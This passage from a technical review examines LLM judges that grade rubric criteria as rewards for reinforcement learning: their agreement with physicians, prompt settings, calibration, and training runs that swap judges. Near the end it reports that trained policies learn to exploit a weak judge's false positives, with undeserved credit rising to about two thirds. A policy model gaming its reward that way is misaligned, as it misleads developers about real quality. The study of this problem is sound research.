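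GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 of the combinations, with the original judge prompt and settings, and obtained 0.707. *MeditronFO* reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B on the full set and 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. So a copier could replace GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B and lose almost no agreement with physicians. But the two judges don't return the same verdicts, since Gemma's HealthBench scores differed from OpenAI's by more than 6 points in either direction.

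A judge can outscore the physicians without knowing more medicine. Each physician sometimes departs from the majority verdict, so a judge that reliably predicts that verdict will match any one physician more often than a second physician does.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a smaller gap between strong and weak judges when they compared them with experts than when they compared them with their panel. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2, and the three panel members had between 79.7 and 80.9. On science criteria, GPT-4o-mini had 74.5 and the others had between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B was about as close to the experts as the panel members were.

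The panel members also seem to agree with one another more than with the experts, although the two comparisons use different measures, rubrics and answers. The models may share some mistakes, or the experts may be inconsistent. These scores can't separate the two explanations.

Training a judge for the task can make it agree more closely with experts. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, GPT-5.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.759 against physicians' judgments, and the project's own judge model reached 0.826.

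### How far the experts agree with each other

Disagreement between experts limits how good any judge can look. In Hisada and colleagues' study, two physicians independently decided whether model answers met 911 criteria. They agreed on 75.6%, with a kappa of 0.51. Suppose that each criterion has a correct verdict and that each physician independently misses it with probability $e$. The two then agree with probability

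$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.756$$

which gives $e \approx 0.14$. A perfect judge would match either physician on only about 86% of the criteria. Two judges that both score near 86% on such labels could differ in ways that the test can't detect.

Clearer criteria would probably not raise this limit by much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench combinations, and that the choice of criterion explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

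Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. This pattern results partly from how the study measured an answer's quality, which it based on the same verdicts, but a weaker form remained after a correction. The disagreement is a problem for training because borderline cases decide much of the ranking within a group.

### The criteria that divide judges

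In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from disputed criteria. They began with 20,685 criteria about following instructions, such as requirements on format, order or tone, and had four models judge one answer to each instruction. They discarded the criteria on which all four models agreed. The four models then judged the remaining criteria again, one at a time, and those on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, judged the rest, and the criteria on which those two agreed became the hard set. Together, the two sets hold 3,486 criteria.

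The benchmark measures balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and on unmet criteria. In the notation used for training, this is $(t + 1 - f)/2$, so $t-f$ is 1 less than twice the balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Easy set | $t-f$ | Hard set | $t-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 0.79 | 75.9% | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 0.74 | 70.2% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 0.80 | 63.9% | 0.28 |
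| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.69 | 56.0% | 0.12 |

Qwen2.5-7B reached only 65.2% on the easy set, a $t-f$ of 0.30. These figures understate everyday accuracy, because the benchmark leaves out every criterion on which the first four judges agreed from the start. They also rank the judges unfairly, because o3, which has the best score on the hard set at 84.8%, helped to set the labels, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the four judges whose disagreements defined that set. When people checked 160 of the labels, they agreed with 85% of them.

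Pan and colleagues' preliminary tests may be more useful to someone copying a rubric without access to experts. When all four judges gave the same verdict, it matched the human label 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for o3 alone. A copier could accept the unanimous verdicts as labels and have people label the rest.

Judges also differ in which kinds of criteria they get wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was right on 94.7% of the criteria about order or sequence and 87.0% of those about tone, while GPT-4o was right on 61.3% of the order criteria and 79.0% of the tone criteria. In training, differences like these change how much each criterion effectively counts. Even if a rubric weighted order and tone equally, GPT-4o would tend to reinforce tone more, and GPT-OSS-120B would tend to reinforce order more.

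In medicine and research, judges disagree most on criteria that need interpretation. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three AI research systems against 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53, close to the agreement between physicians in Hisada and colleagues' study. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

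Criteria that bundle several requirements are another source of error, and they are common. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) counts 609 criteria worded "at least one of the following" and 34 worded "all of the following" among the 5,262 in a mental health benchmark. A judge that confuses the two forms can assess each requirement correctly and still return the wrong verdict.

Small judge models do worst on the varied rubrics that developers train on. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models on Gunjal and colleagues' published science rubrics, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. When the models wrote out their verdicts, macro-F1 rose from 0.41 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.61 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a weighted accuracy of 89% on a simpler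 benchmark, where every rubric had six standardised criteria. Good results on standardised rubrics may therefore not carry over to the ones a copier wants to use. Xie and colleagues got much better verdicts from the same models by reading their internal activity instead of their written answers.

### Consistency and bias

Hisada and colleagues found that 7.3% of verdicts flipped when the same judge graded again. In Mahmoud and colleagues' test, GPT-5 differed from the panel on 7.4% of medical verdicts. The two studies used different judges and rubrics, but the similar rates suggest that some of the disagreement between good judges is noise, which repeated grading would reduce.

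Specific criteria remove much of judges' bias toward length and presentation. In many RubricBench pairs, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better answer less than half the time, and the human rubric raised their accuracy by 33 and 46 points. Some pairs are difficult for other reasons, so reduced bias doesn't account for the whole gain.

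Adding "the answer is not too long" to a rubric may not help much, though, if the judge rarely recognises overlong answers. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of 100 chatbot answers. It recognised 70% of those that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

Judges that compare two answers often favour an answer because of its position. A judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer can't make this error, but when a criterion offers several options, their order can still affect the judge's choice. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the options by default. Without shuffling, GPT-5.4-nano's typical scoring error rose only slightly, from 0.242 to 0.262.

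In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, Gemini 3 Flash scored all three research systems higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, by 0.12 for Google's, 0.15 for OpenAI's and 0.04 for Grok's. If Gemini favoured its own family, the gap should have been largest for Google's system, but it was largest for OpenAI's. Two judges and three systems are too few to rule out family bias, which is one reason Mahmoud and colleagues drew their panel from three developers.

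Many judges are too lenient even when the criteria are specific. Gemini 3 Flash scored the 100 chatbot answers 0.17 too high on average, and most of the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' table make more false positives than false negatives. The direction of the bias depends on the judge and the criteria. For example, Gemma-4-31B is stricter than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's general criteria.

Zhang and colleagues found that some errors remained even when judges used the human rubric. One judge wrote that an answer failed a required criterion but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Another found that two answers met every criterion, then picked a winner by a standard that wasn't in the rubric. These errors are possible because the judge makes the overall choice. Explicit aggregation prevents them, but under implicit aggregation they can directly affect the reward.

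### What fixed answers leave out

The answers in these tests came from models that were not learning from the judge, so the tests can miss a fault in the judge that a policy triggers frequently only after some training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, GPT-4o-mini mistakenly gave credit more often as the policy learned.

An agreement figure also doesn't distinguish random errors from errors that a policy can learn to exploit, and it can't reveal faults in the rubric. If the criteria reward mentioning ten topics and never penalise false statements, every judge may apply them correctly and still give full marks to a long, inaccurate answer.

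A copier could make a fixed-answer test more informative by sampling sixteen answers per prompt from the policy to be trained and comparing the advantages that two judges would assign. This would show whether the judges disagree about which answers to reinforce, which matters more for training than how often their verdicts match. The result would apply only to the first training steps, because the policy's answers change as it trains.

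## How the judge prompt, scoring scale and calibration change the verdict

Someone who has both the rubric and the original judge model still has to choose how to run the judge. The judge can read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once, give a yes-or-no answer or a rating, and write its explanation before or after the verdict. These settings change verdicts, and some also change what the policy learns.

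In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied three of these settings one at a time and trained policies under each. They used the medical and science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, two small policies (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B) and two training judges (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B). GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on two medical and two science test sets, giving 16 comparisons for each change of setting. In the default setup, also the common one, the judge received one criterion per call, wrote an explanation and then gave a yes-or-no verdict.

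### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

Scoring each criterion in a separate call takes more compute because the judge has to process the same answer again each time. It gave the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, mostly by small margins.

Batching the criteria mainly hurt the small judge. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave equal rewards to 32.5% of pairs of answers from the Qwen2.5 policy when it judged criteria separately, and to 57.0% when it judged them together. The share of groups in which all eight answers tied, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from, rose from 4.7% to 25.3%. With GPT-OSS-20B, neither figure changed by more than 0.2 percentage points. Batching also made the small judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric, so the order of the criteria in a copied rubric can matter when the judge is weak.

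Judging several criteria in one call is riskier when the answer is long. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a benchmark of 2,458 criteria with human labels, covering research reports and the step-by-step records of coding agents. The reports average 7,100 tokens (pieces of words) and the coding records 49,400. With four or five criteria per call, all six judges they tested became less accurate on the coding records, often by more than 10 points. On the reports, the changes in accuracy were small, with some increases and some decreases.

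Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive commercial judges with and without batching on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs. Batching didn't change their conclusions about which judges could replace which. Someone who copies a rubric can probably batch safely if the judge is capable and the answers are short.

### Yes or no, or a rating

When the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no, Zhang and colleagues got a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The largest gain with that judge was on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, where the Qwen3 policy's score rose from 0.557 to 0.589.

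Yet GPT-OSS-20B agreed less with a panel of three stronger models when it gave ratings than when it gave yes-or-no verdicts. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because a rating earns partial credit for coming close. Still, someone copying the rubric who chose the format by agreement alone would have picked yes-or-no verdicts and usually trained a worse policy. Ratings probably worked better in training because they left fewer answers tied, so more groups had score differences for GRPO to learn from. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that an accurate reward trains slowly when its scores are too close together.

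### Explanation first or verdict first

In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the judge usually did better when it gave the verdict first and explained it afterwards. This order gave the best or joint best policy in 12 of 16 cases, and it helped the small judge most. Many developers have the judge explain itself first because they assume that reasoning improves the decision. The table compares the small judge in both orders with GPT-OSS-20B in the default order.

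| Policy and test set | Small judge, explanation first | Small judge, verdict first | GPT-OSS-20B, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HealthBench | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.158 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medical questions | 0.266 | 0.275 | 0.280 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ResearchQA | 0.371 | 0.414 | 0.383 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science questions | 0.302 | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HealthBench | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.261 |
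| Qwen3-1.7B, medical questions | 0.313 | 0.324 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ResearchQA | 0.558 | 0.572 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science questions | 0.516 | 0.528 | 0.522 |

In six of the eight rows, putting the verdict before the explanation made the small judge at least as useful as the larger one. Some of these gaps are no bigger than the spread between repeated runs, but the direction is consistent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then stick to it. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, putting the verdict first helped by less than 0.01 on three test sets and hurt by 0.035 on the fourth, so the advantage may not hold for larger models.

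When the explanation was left out and GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers by Qwen3-1.7B, the share of groups in which every answer tied rose from 6.2% to 38.8% over the first 80 steps of one run. The finished policies still scored about the same on both medical tests. Counting ties is an easy way to check a judge prompt, but here it would have been misleading.

More reasoning doesn't always help. In *Decision Models*, Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their tests with the commercial judges set to high reasoning effort and reached the same conclusions.

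### Strict and lenient instructions

The two judges of the bicarbonate question disagreed about whether a dose counts if the answer doesn't state the time period. One sentence in the judge prompt could settle this. Zhang and colleagues tested how many verdicts depend on such a sentence by adding either a strict or a permissive rule to their prompts. Under the strict rule, judges give credit only for what is "directly observable in the response", which is how judge 2 read the criterion. The permissive rule lets them also credit what the answer as a whole reasonably supports, as judge 1 did.

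Peng and colleagues tested whether such wording brings judges closer to human labels. On the coding records, a strict prompt raised balanced accuracy by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. The 11.8-point gain equals about 0.24 in $t-f$, roughly the difference between a mediocre judge and a good one. A prompt that accepted equivalent wording made five of the six judges worse on the coding records. On research reports, no change exceeded 4 points. These tests used a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding criteria, so the individual figures are noisy.

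The errors that Peng and colleagues inspected by hand help explain why no wording suits every judge. Some judges marked a criterion as fully met on partial evidence, while others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding records but too permissive on research reports. A judge prompt may therefore contain corrections for the errors one model makes on one kind of task. If someone who copies the rubric gives the original prompt to a different judge, those corrections can make its verdicts worse.

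A rating scale is another way to handle partly met criteria. A judge that can give 6 out of 10 doesn't have to pass or fail a half-met criterion, but anyone who copies the rubric then depends on how the judge assigns scores like 6.

### Showing the judge a reference answer

A reference answer helps a judge that has no rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench questions. The policy scored 23.9% when its judge saw only the question and the answer, and 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer. Giving the judge a rubric that a model had written without a reference answer worked about as well, at 32.0%.

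A rubric can thus provide much of the information a judge would get from a reference answer. These runs don't show how much a reference adds when the judge already has the rubric. It probably helps most with vague criteria such as "gives the correct dose", which the judge can't check without knowing the dose. The bicarbonate rubric states the dose, so someone who copies it without the reference answer loses little.

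### Combining the verdicts

The first version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, from July 2025, has the best-known comparison of aggregation rules. Using rubrics written by GPT-4o, Gunjal and colleagues scored 0.298 with explicit aggregation and 0.319 with implicit aggregation on the same 1,000 HealthBench questions. Implicit aggregation also scored higher in their revised paper.

However, the comparison changes the scale, the batching and the weighting at once. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ratings tended to help and batching tended to hurt, so the rating scale may account for some of the 0.021 gain. The exact weights may not matter much either. In another test by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

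Formulas for explicit aggregation also differ in how they treat negative totals. The *Autorubric* software of Rao and Callison-Burch subtracts penalties and sets any negative total to zero. Two answers with totals of −0.2 and −0.5 would therefore tie, whereas the published formula of Zhang and colleagues would give them different scores. This affects rubrics with heavy penalties more than the bicarbonate rubric, whose only penalty is one point.

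Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with their exam-style model of criteria, which comes from item response theory. If a criterion has difficulty $b$ and discrimination $a$ (how sharply it separates answers), the probability that an answer of quality $z$ meets it is

$$P(\text{met}) = \Phi\big(a\,(z-b)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps adjusting to the judge's verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable value of $z$ given all the verdicts on the answer.

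For example, two criteria might carry equal points and both have a difficulty of 0, but have discriminations of 2 and 0.5. A weighted sum gives the same reward to an answer that meets only the first criterion and one that meets only the second. With a standard normal prior on quality, item response theory estimates the first answer's quality at +0.36 and the second's at −0.36.

With GPT-5.5 as the judge, this reward trained Qwen3.5-4B to meet 75.1% of criteria on average over four datasets, compared with 73.4% for the weighted sum. It did 0.2 points worse than the weighted sum with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points better with Llama-3.1-8B. Yazdani and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the evidence that the reward produces better policies is weak. The lower cost may be more useful to someone who copies a rubric and rents a judge. When the judge assessed only the most informative half of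 the criteria, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with all criteria judged.

This model learns from the judge's own verdicts, so a copier can fit it without expert labels. For the same reason, the model can't distinguish a difficult criterion from one that the judge wrongly rejects. When Yazdani and colleagues added artificial errors to some of the criteria, their reward stayed closer to the error-free ranking than a simple count of met criteria did. But the simple count did slightly better when they made the judge more lenient toward longer answers, an error that a policy can learn to exploit.

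### Calibrating a judge with labels

Examination boards usually supplement a written mark scheme by having examiners mark sample scripts that senior examiners have already marked. The examiners discuss the differences, then check their marking again before and during the real exam. The samples show conventions that the scheme leaves out, such as how many marks to deduct for an unclear sentence.

Peng and colleagues prepared their human annotators in much the same way. They tried out several professional teams on a pilot set and kept the most accurate one for each type of task. They then trained those teams further, answered their questions and revised the guidelines. The teams and a separate internal group labelled everything independently, which took about 500 hours of skilled work. They agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.81, while the physicians in Hisada and colleagues' study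 reached a kappa of only 0.51. Training probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Peng and colleagues also removed ambiguous criteria and their tasks weren't medical.

Ratings seem to depend especially on unwritten conventions. In *Decision Models*, Rao and Callison-Burch had judges rate essays by English learners. Three commercial language models matched the rounded average human rating only 14% to 30% of the time and tended to rate lower, while each human rater matched the average of the others 51% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated conventions may explain the gap. The written criteria don't force low ratings, however, since Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts, also reached 51% when given the same text.

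A set of marked answers in the prompt is a judge model's closest equivalent of sample scripts. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in *Autorubric* on chemistry exam answers that teaching assistants had graded. Five marked examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the teaching assistants from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 verdicts. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. An older, much smaller model that other researchers had trained on the graded answers reached 86.8%.

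Examples don't help every judge. In a separate test on chatbot answers, removing three examples from the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The three judges were 60%, 51% and 19% accurate, respectively, so the choice of model mattered far more than the examples.

A judge that returns a rating or a probability needs a threshold if the reward formula expects yes or no. Raising the threshold lowers both $t$ and $f$. With labels, a developer can calculate both at every threshold and choose the one that maximizes $t-f$. Without labels, the natural choice is the middle of the scale, which may not suit a lenient judge.

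Using another judge's verdicts in place of expert labels is cheaper, but it can miss errors that the judges share. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident mistakes of Jev, a commercial judge. Other inexpensive judges repeated 96% of them. If their errors were independent, they would have matched about half the time. Stronger models may share fewer errors. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records.

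### Correcting a known error rate

Once a copier knows $t$ and $f$, the earlier formula for the expected reward gives an estimate of the true share of met criteria, $S$. If $r$ is the share that the judge passes, then

$$S = \frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose experts label 400 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and find 200 met and 200 not met. The judge passes 180 of the first group and 40 of the second, so $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.20$. On a new batch of answers to similar questions, it passes 48% of criteria. The corrected share is

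$$S = \frac{0.48-0.20}{0.90-0.20} = 0.40$$

The limited number of labels alone gives this estimate a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. With only 50 labels, it would be about 15 points.

After some training, the judge passes 62% of criteria. If its error rates are unchanged, the true share of criteria met has risen from 40% to 60%. But if the policy has learned to trigger false positives and the false-positive rate $f$ is now 0.40, the true share is only 44%. The copier needs new labels on the trained policy's answers to tell these cases apart.

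This correction makes the reported scores more accurate but doesn't change training, because GRPO's normalisation already has the same effect. To change what the policy learns, the copier has to correct different kinds of criteria separately. In the earlier example, the dose criterion had a weight of 5 and a $t-f$ of 0.5, and the reason criterion had a weight of 4 and a $t-f$ of 0.9. Dividing each weight by its own $t-f$ gives 10 and about 4.4, which restores the intended balance on average. But each mistaken verdict on the dose now moves the reward twice as much.

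The need for labels also limits how finely a copier can calibrate the judge. The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues contain about 155,000 criteria, most of them written for a single question. No one can measure the judge's error rates on each criterion, so the copier would have to group them, for example into doses, explanations and warnings, and assume that the error rates are the same within each group.

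### When the judge model changes

A calibrated judge can change when its provider updates or withdraws the model. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch regraded three AI research systems on a benchmark whose creators had used an older Claude model.

| Research system | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.703 | 0.620 | −0.083 |
| Google | 0.693 | 0.692 | −0.001 |
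| Grok | 0.441 | 0.579 | +0.138 |

The top two systems changed places, and no single correction would turn one set of scores into the other. The judge prompts also differed, so the newer model may not account for the whole change.

Two runs that name the same judge model may still use different settings. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran the study in *Decision Models*, DeepSeek's own service used high reasoning effort by default, while the default at OpenRouter, which resells access to models, was undocumented. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 for the other judges, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna allowed only 1.0.

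To detect such changes, a developer can have the judge regularly grade a fixed set of labelled answers. Grading the set twice on the same day shows how many verdicts change by chance. In Yazdani and colleagues' repeated tests, GPT-5.5 departed from its own majority verdict 1.3% of the time. For a judge that steady, a much larger change would suggest a new model or setting. After an update, the developer should measure $t$ and $f$ again for each kind of criterion, since opposite shifts can cancel out and leave the overall pass rate unchanged.

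If a provider announces that it will withdraw a judge model, the developer can save the judge's verdicts on a large and varied set of answers before losing access. A copier who downloads an open model avoids this problem by keeping the file.

### What a copier can guess, test or only label

Some settings are conventional enough that a copier can guess them. For instance, the default prompt from Zhang and colleagues and the prompt printed by Mahmoud and colleagues have the same rules for criteria with several parts and for lists of examples. A copier can also usually tell the sign of a penalty from the criterion.

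The copier can use short trials to decide whether to batch, whether to use ratings and where to put the explanation. Each version can be run on the policy's own answers to look at the ties, with repeated calls to see how stable the verdicts are. Because ties predicted the training result poorly in at least one case, a small training run is a better test. It needn't cost much. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 in judge fees for 50 training steps with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The copier still needs a reference judge to compare the results.

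Choosing how strict the judge should be, setting its thresholds and correcting its errors all require labeled examples. Someone copying the rubric can run a strict and a lenient prompt on the same answers, find the criteria where the verdicts differ, and spend the experts' time on those. A few hundred saved verdicts from the original judge would also show which reading the developer used, but they would carry over that judge's mistakes.

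## Training runs that change only the judge

The most direct way to measure a judge's contribution is to train the same policy several times on the same prompts and rubrics, changing only the judge. Several research groups have done this. One replacement judge halved the improvement from training, while another preserved the full improvement despite being much smaller than the original judge.

### Five judges, one set of rubrics

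Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. Each judge received the whole rubric, without weights, and returned a single rating with no explanation. Each run lasted 100 steps and used about 800 of the roughly 20,000 prompts in its set.

The table shows scores on the 3,931 English conversations in HealthBench, with answers graded first by GPT-4o-mini and then by GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not used in the training. The last column shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, averaged over ten orderings of the answer choices.

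| Training judge | HealthBench, graded by GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | – | 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | 37.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | – | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 38.4% |

In the first column, the best and worst judges differ by 0.043, about half of the largest gain from training. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their training judge, so it can serve as the original judge here. On these figures, the rubrics have a portability of 0.99 with DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.79 with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.48 with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

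But GPT-4o-mini was grading a policy that had been trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. When GLM-5.3-Flash graded the same answers, that policy's score fell by 0.031, while the score of the policy trained with DeepSeek fell by only 0.007, which left the GPT-4o-mini policy well behind. Some of its original score therefore probably reflects what GPT-4o-mini in particular rewards.

A more expensive judge did not help. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with GPT-4o as the judge, paying $18.42 in judge fees where GPT-4o-mini would have cost about $1. That policy scored 0.335 when graded by GPT-4o-mini and 0.285 when graded by GLM-5.3-Flash, both lower than the scores of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini.

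The science results are much less clear. On half of the GPQA questions, averaged over five training runs per judge, accuracy ranged from 0.345 with DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.406 with the best judge. With all the questions and ten answer orders, the range shrank to 2.3 points, and the best policies were only 1.4 points above the untrained model. Training barely improved the score with any judge, so the test is of little use for comparing them.

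The policies' strengths also varied with the judge. The policy trained with DeepSeek as judge did better than the one trained with GPT-4o-mini on emergency referrals and on asking for missing context, but worse on expressing uncertainty and on tasks with health data. All five policies did worse than the untrained model on the 132 conversations about clear emergencies, so someone who copied these rubrics could not have fixed that problem by choosing another of the judges tested.

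### Why averaging two judges failed

Liu and colleagues averaged the ratings of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, which could combine the strengths of the two judges. The policy trained on the averaged ratings scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 scored by policies trained with each judge alone.

Averaging two judges only halves an error that one of them consistently makes on a certain kind of answer. In four later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the judges disagreed strongly on about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. One rubric required the answer to state that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, but the policy's answer argued that doing so could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The average of about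 3.5 would still rank it above a mediocre answer that both judges rated 3.

Liu and colleagues therefore changed the average in two ways. They first used the judge's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible rating before it outputs one. From these probabilities they calculated each judge's expected rating $E_j$ and variance $\text{Var}_j$, and combined the judges as

$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+\text{Var}_j}$$

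Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a 4 and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4 and 3, and their confidences are 1 and 0.5. Weighting the ratings by confidence gives 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

The second change was to ignore answers on which the judges disagreed strongly. If the ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points, the training program replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in the group. This made the answer's advantage zero, so the policy learned nothing from it.

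Ignoring disputed answers raised the score of the Gemini and DeepSeek pair from 0.307 to 0.347. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, only weighting by confidence gave 0.330, slightly worse than either judge by itself. Weighting by confidence and ignoring disputed answers together gave 0.364, the best result in the study, and that policy also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash graded it. The judge fees were $4.46. If GPT-4o-mini is again the original judge, this pair has a portability of 1.30, so a copier with two cheap judges could do better than the developer with one.

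The method may be less reliable than that figure suggests. On a subset of 1,000 conversations, raising the disagreement threshold from 30% to 35% of the scale lowered the Gemini and DeepSeek pair's score from 0.330 to 0.273. The change affected only about 3% of the training answers, but the score fell by more than the gap between the best and worst of the five single judges. Liu and colleagues treat 30% as the best setting, but random variation between training runs is at least as plausible an explanation for the drop. If runs vary that much, some of the differences between single judges may be random too.

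### A weak judge over a long run

Mahmoud and colleagues compared only two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, but trained for much longer. Each run took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through five passes over either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. All other settings were the same.

To see what the policy was gaining, they compared each checkpoint with the one 25 steps earlier on 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three members of the reference panel reject:

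$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 4 and 3, and the whole panel rejects only the second, the rate is 4/12, or 33%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
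| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was undeserved. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the undeserved share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The starting rate of 39% is a share of newly credited criteria, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10% of medical criteria that the judge wrongly accepted in the fixed-answer test. A verdict that has just changed is more likely to concern a borderline criterion, so errors are more common among newly credited criteria than among all verdicts. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out, leaving mostly errors among the new credits. The rate measures the share of errors in the latest gains, and a rise doesn't by itself prove that the judge has become easier to fool.

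As a separate check, GPT-4.1 grades answers to 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The last column of the table shows how portable the rubrics are if GPT-OSS-120B is the original judge and GPT-4o-mini is the copier's judge.

| Training step | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 | – |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 | 0.78 |
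| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 | 0.66 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 | 0.66 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.62 |

After 50 steps, the two judges had produced equally good policies. With GPT-4o-mini, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, it kept rising until about step 350 and then stayed level. Theory predicts this pattern when a policy can learn to trigger a judge's errors.

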